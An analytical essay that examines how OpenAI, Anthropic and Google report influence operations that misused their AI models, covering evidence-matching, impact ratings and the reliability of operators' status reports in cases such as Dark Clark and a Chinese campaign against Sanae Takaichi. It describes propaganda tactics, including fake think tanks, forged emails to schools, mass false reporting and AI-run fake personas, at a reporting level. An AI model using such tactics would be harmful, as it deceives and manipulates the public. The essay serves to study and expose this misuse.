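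Under "actor", OpenAI said it had banned accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Under "behaviour", it described how the users gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, asked it to suggest themes for replies, and then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted these comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran, and Facebook accounts with no friends posted them under news stories. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the campaign. Under "completions", OpenAI described the comments, which praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, whom some comments called "Princess Fiona". Under "impact", it said that no comment it found had drawn more than single-digit likes, shares or replies, and it put the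 operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. It named the case "High Five", partly after the five channels.

OpenAI often can't name the company behind an operation and gives only a country, with a hedge such as "likely" or "very likely". It relies on evidence such as the language of the prompts, the hours when the users were active, and the companies or superiors they mentioned. Users' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence. In a June 2025 case, "Sneer Review", one user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence to confirm it.

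Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale OpenAI uses for its impact ratings, is the first author listed on its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which has the same title as the June report. His involvement probably makes the ratings more consistent, but outsiders rarely have the data to rate a case for themselves.

Outside researchers once led OpenAI to correct a rating. In October 2024 OpenAI had put "Stop News", a Russian operation with fake news sites aimed at Africa and Britain, in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with several British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the websites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI moved the operation down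 to Category Two. Researchers could check the original rating because the evidence for it was on public websites.

### From a generated text to a public post

A prompt shows what somebody wanted written but not whether it was posted, so OpenAI's investigators look for the generated text online. When they find the same wording, they can look at the account that posted it, its other posts, and other accounts that posted text from the same batch. OpenAI calls this "open-source" investigation, meaning that it uses public information, but doesn't explain how it runs the searches.

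A match between ChatGPT output and an online post is stronger evidence when the text is longer. Two people are very unlikely to write the same 40-word paragraph independently, but a real supporter of President Marcos might easily write the same six words of praise as ChatGPT. For short comments, the evidence has to come from a pattern, such as dozens of accounts with no friends posting lines from the same batch of output.

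Editing also makes it harder to match published text to the original. OpenAI compared an article by a Russian-linked user with the version on a Ghanaian website, where the em dashes had been removed, leaving one sentence garbled. A search for the exact original sentence would have missed the published one.

In "Sneer Review", OpenAI used matching to judge engagement. Accounts in that operation posted a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. ChatGPT had generated 220 comments for the video, and TikTok displayed 199. OpenAI inferred that the operation had probably written most of the visible comments. That is a reasonable guess, but the totals alone don't establish it, because many of the generated comments may never have been posted. The number of visible comments whose text matched generated ones would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI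 doesn't give it.

Matching works less well when ChatGPT produces only part of the content. The "Stop News" operators had it write video scripts in Russian, cut them into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each piece, apparently to use in another company's model. OpenAI found the resulting videos on TikTok but couldn't tell which service had made them. It also found a French caption with "ces" where "ses" belonged, a mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI concluded that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

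### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI doesn't publish the full prompts or a list of the accounts that posted the results. It also doesn't say how many suspicious clusters its investigators examined, how many turned out to be innocent, or how many real operations it chose not to write about. OpenAI said the part of its October 2025 report on users linked to the Chinese government was drawn from "a selection" of the cases it had disrupted, but didn't explain how it chose them.

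There are good reasons for some of this, since prompts can contain other people's personal information and operators read what companies publish about them. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM's finding that "Stop News" drastically cut its use of AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta had written about it. The marketing company behind "High Five" apparently tried several times to get back onto ChatGPT. But if operators change their habits in response to the reports, a later report with fewer AI images isn't good evidence that AI images have stopped being useful to them.

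Outsiders can still check some of OpenAI's claims. In February 2026 the company described articles on African news websites by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI had searched Norway's national research archive and the university's library and found nobody of that name. It had also traced the author photograph to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Anyone can repeat those searches and read the 53 articles published under Godsin's name, but they have to take OpenAI's word that a ChatGPT user in Russia wrote some of them.

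### Fish Food

In another case in the February 2026 report, OpenAI could compare several pieces of AI-written text with one another. It banned accounts linked to Rybar, the Russian network whose plans for African elections came up earlier, and named the case "Fish Food" because *rybar* means "fisherman". Users typically wrote prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish.

Rybar published some of this under its own name, so that part wasn't covert. But the main user also had ChatGPT write batches of English comments, and OpenAI found many of them, word for word, on X and Telegram accounts that declared no link to Rybar. Four Telegram accounts each posted a comment from one batch, and two of the comments quoted the other two, so readers would have seen what looked like people responding to each other. The user also pasted in an article that accused Germany of building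 an influence network in Moldova, and three Telegram channels then posted three of the generated comments, each with a link to the article. OpenAI couldn't establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to these accounts, whose owners might have been Rybar's staff, paying clients or sympathisers.

In the most informative batch, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The seventh may have been edited, deleted or never posted. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

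The comparison supports that claim. All six tweets were AI-written and shared a model, a prompt and an operator, so none of these factors can explain why their results differed. But the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one.

The larger account's tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the smaller account's, and follower numbers don't account for the whole gap. The larger account got about 25 views per 100 followers and the smaller one about 7. At the larger account's rate, the smaller one would have had around 200 views instead of 57. X may promote posts from big accounts more, the two tweets may not have been equally good, or the operator may have saved the best one for the biggest audience. Each tweet went out on only one account, so the effect of the wording can't be fully separated from the effect of the account. Posting every tweet from every account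 would have been a cleaner test, though it would presumably have made the coordination obvious.

The batch contains no human text, so it can't be used to judge whether AI text does better or worse. If a tweet written by Rybar's own staff would have had 150,000 views on the larger account, AI made no difference to reach. If the staff's tweet would have had 300,000 views, AI halved the audience, and if 75,000, AI doubled it. The figures fit all three possibilities. OpenAI mentions that the accounts sometimes posted material its models had not generated, but comparing the two kinds of post on the same account wouldn't reliably compare AI with human text, because the other material may have come from another company's model and OpenAI has no way to tell.

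### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI could not see most of the operation behind the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank it exposed in August 2026. The operation's ChatGPT users wrote prompts in Russian and told the model to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. OpenAI banned them for generating social media posts, but none of the material it found on the institute's website had come from its models.

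| Part of the operation | Where it came from | How OpenAI could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | ChatGPT | It matched generated text to public posts |
| Logos for a dozen Telegram channels | ChatGPT | One of the banned users had generated them |
| Articles under the names of well-known academics | Mostly copied | It found originals for 34 of a sample of 36 |
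| Critical reports on countries, and the "sovereignty index" behind them | Unknown, but not OpenAI's models | Its own records, presumably |
| People in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences | Unknown | Traces online |

The copied articles made the website look respectable. One, on the economic corridor between China and Pakistan, was by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, but the institute credited it to someone at Nottingham. Another, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute and appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. The website also listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers say the institute behind the website falsely claimed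 them as affiliates.

OpenAI describes the 36 articles as linked to the institute's experts between September 2025 and May 2026 but doesn't explain how it chose them, so the share that was copied may not hold for the whole website. If they were a random sample, the true share of copied articles would probably lie between about 81% and 99%.

Text that was "not generated by our models" could still have been generated by other AI. One article on the website calls Germany's last government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that coalition the *Ampelkoalition* ("traffic light coalition") after the parties' colours, so a machine translator had presumably left the Russian word in place. Software that OpenAI couldn't observe therefore probably helped to write the website. If the users had written their social media posts with the same software, OpenAI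 might never have found the institute.

OpenAI's view of the rest of the operation is equally incomplete. The operation's users made logos for Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what the channels were doing. That suggests they were monitoring the channels, but not that they ran them all. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't determine how the people in Israel, the institute and the users in Russia were connected. It put the operation at the lower end of Category Three and considered it significant for what the operators had built, since the typical post had few views.

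### Why OpenAI publishes, and the data centre report

OpenAI says it publishes these reports so that other companies, governments and the public can recognise influence operations and stop them. Such reports can help even competitors. After reading one by Anthropic, OpenAI recognised an actor it had removed the year before.

OpenAI also uses the reports to make a political case. They open with its mission, and several refer to its proposals for US government AI policy, which include keeping AI from authoritarian states. The reports can also reassure readers. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, but does not explain how it arrived at the number.

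OpenAI's interests are clearest in its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. It describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from the People's Republic of China (PRC). One, which OpenAI thinks belonged to a private company working for provincial governments, produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted them with links to real news stories about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available. The other cluster produced cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to depict Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

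OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, and local opposition can delay their construction. A finding that Chinese operators have joined the opposition is therefore useful to the company, whether or not it is true. It is unclear how far this interest shaped the report.

OpenAI's decision to publish isn't suspicious in itself. The company had already published many cases with hardly any audience, including "High Five" and "Stop News", which had no bearing on its business. The report's central conclusion also runs against OpenAI's interest, since a company trying to discredit its critics would have had reasons to make the operation look bigger. OpenAI instead put the activity in Category One, the lowest, reported that most posts got little or no engagement, and described the public's worries about energy prices as existing and sincere.

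The framing is more open to question, because OpenAI could have used the same evidence to write a report on the harassment of Chinese exiles that mentioned data centres in passing. OpenAI calls data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership" and ends under the heading "AI-enabled influence operations come for AI", but the data centre comments were only part of what the first cluster did. The same users tried to generate insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, which the model refused to write. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in America to coax a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel into criticising the country.

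The report also covers a set of X accounts claiming that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI calls the claims "entirely false" and is the only source for that. None of these accounts seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company's access to prompts doesn't help here. OpenAI linked them to the tariff campaign because they reposted its accounts and because accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours of each other. That is decent evidence of a connection, but an outsider would need the account names to check how many unrelated accounts did the same thing. X appears to have independently suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet.

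Even the rating is hard to follow. OpenAI says it chose Category One because the activity was on one platform, but earlier in the report it says that the first cluster's output was posted on several, which would put it in at least Category Two. Perhaps OpenAI rated only the posts it had matched, which were on X. The difference is small, but a reader with the list of posts could easily have settled the question.

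The effect of OpenAI's incentives is hardest to test in the cases it chooses not to publish. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many cases it examines or how it chooses among them, so the absence of a covert campaign in favour of data centres from its reports would be very weak evidence that it hadn't found one.

Others who cite OpenAI's findings can also drop the qualifications. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates* credits the operators in its headline with an effect that OpenAI hadn't found. The article quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, saying that the Chinese Communist Party works to divide Americans, including over data centres. The idea that China would do this has some independent support, since ASPI and the security firm Mandiant had earlier documented fake accounts attacking foreign rare-earth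 companies that competed with Chinese ones. But neither that precedent nor OpenAI's evidence suggests that Chinese accounts caused much of the opposition to data centres.

### Anthropic's and Google's reports

In April 2025, Anthropic described an operation for paying clients, which it called "influence-as-a-service", that used a model differently from most of OpenAI's cases. In "High Five" and "Fish Food", people generated text with a model and then had to decide where to post it. Anthropic's users let Claude make part of that decision. For more than 100 accounts, each with its own persona, Claude chose whether to like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, according to the client's political aims. Anthropic reported that the accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones and that none of their content had gone viral. The first figure includes cases in which a fake account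 commented and nobody answered, so it measures activity more than audience.

This Anthropic report led OpenAI to recognise an actor it had removed in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The ban evidently didn't end the business, which was using a competitor's model by the following year. Adding up the companies' totals would therefore count one operator twice. OpenAI spotted the overlap only because Anthropic had published enough detail, and nobody knows how many other overlaps there are.

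Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, groups misuse of the company's Gemini model by country and describes what operators asked for, mainly research, translation and drafts, whereas OpenAI follows one operation from its prompts to its posts. Google also reported that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of all use by influence operators, a kind of proportion OpenAI rarely gives. The figure covers only the users Google identified on one product. Iran's share of AI-assisted operations worldwide may differ, and a country whose operators prefer open-weight models would barely register. But researchers could learn more about trends from proportions counted the same way over successive years than from a handful of selected cases.

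### Has AI brought efficiency without reach?

OpenAI's reports have repeatedly concluded that operators use AI to do familiar work faster and that this has not won them bigger audiences. In October 2025 the company wrote that operators were fitting AI into their existing ways of working. A year later it described two new operations as very similar to those from before AI, with some tasks made easier.

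The reports give good but limited evidence that ChatGPT saves operators work. One user got seven tweets from one prompt. The data centre cluster asked for code to automate logging in to several platforms, and had ChatGPT sort usernames and links for spreadsheets, dull work that somebody would otherwise have had to do. But OpenAI sees only the work that operators bring to ChatGPT. It doesn't know how long the same job used to take or how many people it needed, so nobody can use these reports to calculate how much time or labour was saved.

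On reach, the ratings from 2025 and 2026 vary more than the conclusion suggests.

| Operation | Report | Main route to an audience | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | June 2025 | Comments and videos on TikTok and X | Low end of Three, if the engagement was real |
| High Five | June 2025 | Comments on TikTok and Facebook | Two |
| Stop News | October 2025 | Fake news sites and videos with an AI newsreader | Two |
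| Nine-emdash Line (China-linked, on the South China Sea) | October 2025 | Social media posts, mostly on X | Two |
| Fish Food | February 2026 | X and Telegram accounts, some very large | Top of Three |
| Rudnev campaign | February 2026 | Facebook pages, and articles in regional news outlets | Low end of Four |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" | February 2026 | Articles on African news sites | Low end of Four |
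| Data centre and tariff campaigns | June 2026 | Comments and cartoons on X | One |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | A fake think tank, promoted on social media | Low end of Three |
| Bogus Bylines (Iranian) | October 2026 | Articles by invented journalists, and social media comments | Four for the articles, Two for the comments |
| Dark Clark (Russian) | October 2026 | A front organisation and forged documents | Five |

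Every operation rated Four or higher got material into the news, and none that relied on its own social media accounts was rated above Three. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across all 30 of its influence cases, where operations that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further. This pattern is partly true by definition, because planting an article in a mainstream outlet gets an operation rated Four no matter how few people read it.

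Some of the low-rated operations had videos with many views. One TikTok video from "Stop News", rated Two, had 63,300 views, though another had 87, and its YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views a video. OpenAI kept it at Two because it saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos. The Rudnev campaign was rated Four for its articles in the Argentinian press, but how many people read them is unknown. Some "High Five" videos had more than a million views, but OpenAI distrusts those figures because so many of the comments underneath were fake.

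The Iranian case is the best challenge to the claim of little reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) covers a group that invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles on the conflict between America and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 of the group's articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though only some fraction of them will have seen any one article. The group also used the same model to generate batches of social media comments, but these drew few likes or replies.

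ChatGPT may have helped more with the articles than with the comments. Nobody vets a comment on X before it appears, and even in perfect English it is one among thousands. Editors do read pitches, and they might reject one partly because its English is awkward. The operators used ChatGPT to refine long articles and draft the emails pitching them. They published six or seven articles a month, which one diligent freelancer could manage, so any gain was probably more in the quality of the English than in the number of articles. But a good human editor could also have polished the articles, and Russian operations were placing articles by invented experts long before ChatGPT. It is impossible to say how much of the articles' reach is due to AI without knowing how often editors rejected the group's pitches before it had ChatGPT.

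Operations that post comments seem to be limited by distribution, which extra text does little to improve. "High Five" generated several hundred comments for one story from the broadcaster ABS-CBN that drew some 23,000 comments, so they made up a few per cent of the total at most. An operator that posted ten times as many would mostly bury its own earlier comments or trigger a spam filter. It would gain more from a single account with 600,000 followers, which ChatGPT can't quickly create.

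AI might still help an operation build an audience over a year. The Chinese company behind the data centre posts had ChatGPT edit a report on running Facebook accounts, which recommended everyday personas, lifestyle posts to establish them, and backup accounts in case Facebook removed the originals. In Anthropic's case, the model itself chose which posts each persona should engage with. If AI makes it easy to keep hundreds of accounts looking like real people for years, operations could slowly gain reach, and reports written a few months in would miss it.

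Several of the low ratings partly reflect how early OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI says it stopped "Sneer Review" in its infancy, which partly explains the operation's small audience. A ban also cuts off access to only one company's product. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found some of the "Nine-emdash Line" accounts on X, and according to OpenAI they had kept posting after losing access to ChatGPT.

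## Operators' status reports found in ChatGPT accounts

Some operators also paste draft reports to their superiors into ChatGPT to improve the wording. These reports describe what the team has done, which tools it used and what it achieved, so OpenAI can learn about work done without its models.

Early examples were modest. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes a group that had ChatGPT write marketing material for a social media monitoring tool. According to the group, the tool had already supplied China's security services with reports about protests. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that, a few months later, Chinese propagandists were drafting performance reviews of their own posting. The two most detailed cases, one from China and one from Russia, came in 2026.

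Operators didn't write these reports for the public, so the reports can be more candid than anything operators would publish, but each writer also had a reason to please their boss.

### A refused plan and a finished campaign

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, and was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. The user's plan had six parts:

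- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints emailed to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

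The model refused, and the user ended the exchange. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The report covered the first five themes, left out Inner Mongolia, and described the campaign as already under way. The user wrote that the team had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and had ChatGPT edit other reports on similar campaigns, mostly against Chinese dissidents. OpenAI then had to work out how much of the reported activity had really happened.

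### Following the hashtag

One hashtag in the report was a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing drawings, starting in late October. The posts included memes. One showed Takaichi's picture next to that of a nationalist group's leader, and another was a complaint that American beef had taken half of Japan's market.

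Many of the accounts dated from late October too. One Pixiv user had posted everything on 27 October, the day somebody opened a YouTube channel with the same material. A second version of the hashtag appeared in November, with the same meaning but in more natural Japanese. The YouTube channel uploaded one video of Takaichi three times, first under an English title, then the old hashtag, then the new one, so the same people were probably behind both versions and had corrected their Japanese.

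The user is unlikely to have noticed a real Japanese hashtag and claimed it for the team, because hardly anybody was using it. More importantly, the user had typed out the campaign's themes about two weeks before it appeared, whereas someone taking credit for other people's work would learn about it afterwards.

The evidence about who employed the user is less direct. OpenAI doesn't explain how it linked the account to law enforcement, but it did find connections to earlier Chinese operations. One X account that posted the hashtag in November had been active only once before, over a few days in January 2025, when it posted nine replies attacking the dissident Teacher Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. American prosecutors and Meta had already tied Chinese police to campaigns against dissidents abroad.

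### Four views on YouTube

The campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. By 28 November, its most popular YouTube video had four views. Its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and its posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions. That fits the low end of Category Two, where OpenAI had put an earlier Iranian operation with a similarly small audience.

These figures may understate the operation's reach. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI counted what was still online weeks later. Only the platforms could find out how many views the removed accounts' posts had received.

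The audience may have been small, since new accounts have few followers and these had only days to gain any. But platforms may have caught the most active accounts first, leaving only the least-seen posts. A search for hashtags would also miss any emails to politicians and any influencer who agreed to help. One influencer with a large following could have reached more people than all the fake accounts together, though the user claimed only that the team had asked for help.

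The figure of almost 200 also comes from the user. It is more believable than a boast, because people don't usually invent failures when writing to their superiors. But blaming the platforms is a convenient way to explain a poor result.

In another admission, which is harder to discount, the user recorded in one update that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation itself, which the user said had thousands of accounts.

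### Which claims OpenAI could confirm

Besides the Takaichi campaign, the user mentioned more than 100 tactics, and OpenAI looked for public traces of some of them.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The teams built a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" with personal information on over 20 dissidents | A site with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 | Whether this user's colleagues built it |
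| They spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | News coverage of fake obituaries and gravestones in August 2023, and an X account that posted one that month | Who ran the account |
| They created fake dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
| They got X to restrict Hui Bo's account by filing thousands of false reports | X had restricted the account by 29 November 2025 | Whether anyone sent the reports, and whether they caused the restriction |
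| They posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident | Nothing, as the user didn't name the dissident | Whether it happened |
| 300 people in one province worked on influence operations | Nothing | The number, and what counts as an operator |
| Teams in the province had tried out DeepSeek and Qwen models | Nothing direct | Whether they did, and for what |

Anyone could have read about most of the events in the confirmed claims. OpenAI had written about the website in 2024, and Voice of America's Chinese service had covered the false death in 2023. The matches show that the user was describing real events, but not that the user's colleagues carried them out. The Takaichi hashtag is much better evidence because few people knew about it.

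OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many of the user's claims it tried and failed to corroborate. If it found traces of eight claims out of ten, the user was probably a reliable witness, but if it found eight out of eighty, the user may have been mixing fact with invention. Finding the websites the user described doesn't show that the user was honest about threatening visits, which don't leave such traces.

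Some of the user's claims about results fit poorly with the public evidence. The reports described dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up. But at the end of November, Teacher Li, Hui Bo and a pro-Taiwan account that the teams had singled out were all still active on X. Those three may have persisted while others gave up, and OpenAI warns against dismissing the claims, given that the user also described pressure on dissidents' families and the interrogation of a young woman inside China.

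The staffing claim needs the most caution because it is easy to extrapolate from. OpenAI's summary gives a figure of "at least hundreds of staff", based on one user who mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. Nothing in the reports suggests that every region has a team of that size, so they don't support multiplying 300 by mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions to get 9,300. It is also unclear whether the 300 worked full-time or included police officers who posted occasionally.

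### Dark Clark

OpenAI found many more status reports in a Russian operation that it exposed on 8 October 2026 and named "Dark Clark". Its users worked from Russia through VPNs, which hide a user's location. According to Bot Mutiny, they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports covered work across Latin America, most of it meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, and exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

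The name comes from "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. The International Burke Institute had mostly copied other people's work, but this centre paid real researchers, who published original work and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) puts the centre's output at more than 60 articles.

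Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the users discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire, which is how OpenAI could tell that the Russians ran the centre and weren't just watching it. This is good evidence because an operator who wanted to impress a superior might claim to control a think tank, but has little reason to make up details as routine as its pay grades.

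The operators reported that in one hoax, in May 2026, they posed as the education authority for Lima and emailed schools in Peru, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hold responsible for massacres. They told their superiors that some schools did so and sent back photographs. They also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press.

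*OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, an article on the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews, adds that the emails invented a national day of cultural diversity and that the fraud came to light only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made an official enquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. It also describes a similar trick in Ecuador, where some schools staged an oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the American military contractor Blackwater. Ecuador's education minister publicly condemned it.

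Other hoaxes drew reactions. In March the fact-checker Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, a fake recording of a water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it.

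The fact-check and the denial came months before OpenAI published anything, so neither depended on the company's account. They are good evidence that the hoaxes existed and had spread far enough to worry somebody, but not of who was responsible.

OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and BlackSeaNews reports that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own. Suppose a team claims 20 incidents, but it caused 12 and found the other 8 in the news. An investigator who checks only whether each incident took place will confirm all 20.

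Investigators need some sign that the operators knew about an incident before it was public. Antoniuk reports that some of the Dark Clark users had ChatGPT write scripts for fake recordings and text for fake leaked documents, some of which later appeared online. A script written before the recording links the user who requested it to the hoax about as firmly as the October plan links the Chinese user to the Takaichi campaign. The link between the operators and the emails to schools in Lima depends more on the operators' own claims, though the ministry's warning and matching press stories support it.

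### Why Dark Clark got a Five

This was the first operation OpenAI had put in Category Five, which on Nimmo's scale means that a celebrity or leading politician has amplified the content. The clearest candidate is the Polish member of the European Parliament whose reaction appeared in some of the stories about the Peruvian schools. Johnson's article instead emphasises the fact-checks and official denials. The category alone doesn't distinguish a politician who spreads a hoax from a minister who draws attention to it by condemning it.

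There is also a case for Category Six, which covers direct effects in the world. Ecuadorian schools held a ceremony because of a forged instruction, and an embassy took up the Peruvian case with the authorities. These effects were small, and OpenAI may have thought them too small for the top of the scale, but investigators of influence operations seldom see any effect on what people do.

The rating can't be attributed to AI, however. ChatGPT improved the Spanish and sped up the paperwork, but the hoaxes that drew the strongest reactions depended on a plausible email address, knowledge of local politics and a school that didn't check.

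The first Category Five rating in two and a half years of reports does not show that operations are becoming more effective. In most earlier cases, OpenAI had to start with a generated comment and search for the account that posted it. In this case, the operators' status reports described their greatest successes, and investigators could look up each one. If the staff had written the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have seen only a few forged documents and a quiet research centre, and rated the same operation Category Two or Three.

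### The Politology papers

Leaked documents might provide a check on the operators' claims. In February 2026 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners published an investigation based on internal papers from Politology, also known as La Compañía. This Russian organisation grew out of the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency. According to Lautman's summary of the papers, Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over the organisation, and more than 60 operatives were recruiting journalists and paying local media in Africa and Latin America.

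Two of the activities Dark Clark claimed match ones that investigators had already linked to Politology. One was a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and the other was graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. The users also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation.

The most obvious explanation is that the operators worked for Politology. But they searched the news for incidents to claim and could have found the collars there, and a rival team might be as interested in Politology as its own staff. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was behind both, but BlackSeaNews names Politology as the organisation that ran the campaign.

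Most of what the Dark Clark users reported can't be checked against the papers, which came out before the events. The emails to Peruvian schools and the Bolivian recording both date from May, three months after the investigation appeared. Older incidents could be compared, most usefully where both sets of documents mention something obscure, such as a salary, a local employee or a payment to a newspaper. If both listed the same name on the same payroll, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

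Invoices could also help. In July 2026 another group of investigators, All Eyes on Wagner, found that Politology had been paying for subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. The bills were tied to a man who coordinated its work in the Central African Republic. The group did not establish a connection to the Dark Clark accounts. OpenAI is in a better position to look for one, since it presumably knows who paid for the accounts it banned.

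### Bogus Bylines

"Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day, also drafted internal reports with ChatGPT. It placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI thought it looked like a company running a campaign for a client, but couldn't identify the company.

If so, the reports probably had to justify a fee. Contractors in this position have a strong motive to inflate their results, as the Russian Social Design Agency did. Claims about articles are harder to inflate than claims about most kinds of work, because a client can click on a link to see whether an article exists. Figures for how many people read the articles or changed their minds deserve more distrust, because the client can't easily check them.

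The articles are also the easiest part for outsiders to check. OpenAI didn't name the publications, but Bot Mutiny notes that NPR identified two, the British-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos. The second complicates the rating because an article there is closer to a long social media post than to a story in the mainstream press. Daily Kos told NPR that the section is separate from its staff's work, and according to a disclaimer, staff don't review the posts before they appear.

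OpenAI's rating of Four seems fair for the articles that an editor accepted, though the outlets were small or medium-sized. It would be generous for the rest, and the total of nearly 100 also includes articles that one site republished from another. A breakdown by outlet, noting which ones have editors, would show how much of the rating depends on each group.

### How far to trust a report to the boss

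The reports are still useful despite operators' motive to exaggerate, because that motive affects some statements more than others. Claims that the team made a dissident give up or got a government into trouble are the most doubtful, because the superior probably wants to hear them and can't easily find out whether the team was responsible. Budgets, working hours and pay are much less tempting to invent, and a superior who funds the team may know them already. Statements that make the author look bad, such as the figure of fewer than 150 successful posts out of more than 50,000, deserve the most trust.

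Even these details came from drafts. OpenAI could see what a user pasted in and what ChatGPT gave back, but not whether the user changed the numbers or sent the result to anyone. A chatbot asked to make a report more persuasive may also turn "some posts" into "extensive activity", so investigators should quote the user's draft rather than the polished version. OpenAI doesn't always make clear in its write-ups which version it is paraphrasing.

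Another risk is that an operator could write a fake report for OpenAI to find, now that OpenAI has shown publicly that it reads them. In 2018 the Internet Research Agency publicly boasted of influence it didn't have, and a fake status report that reached newspapers through an AI company's investigation would be a more convincing boast. Nothing suggests that this happened in the 2026 cases, and the amount of failure described in the Chinese reports makes it less likely.

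### Models that run out of sight

The Chinese user also wrote about AI use that OpenAI can't observe. According to the reports, teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write documents, and they mostly ran open-weight models on their own machines. One monthly report listed three models that teams in the province had experimented with: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which identifies objects in pictures.

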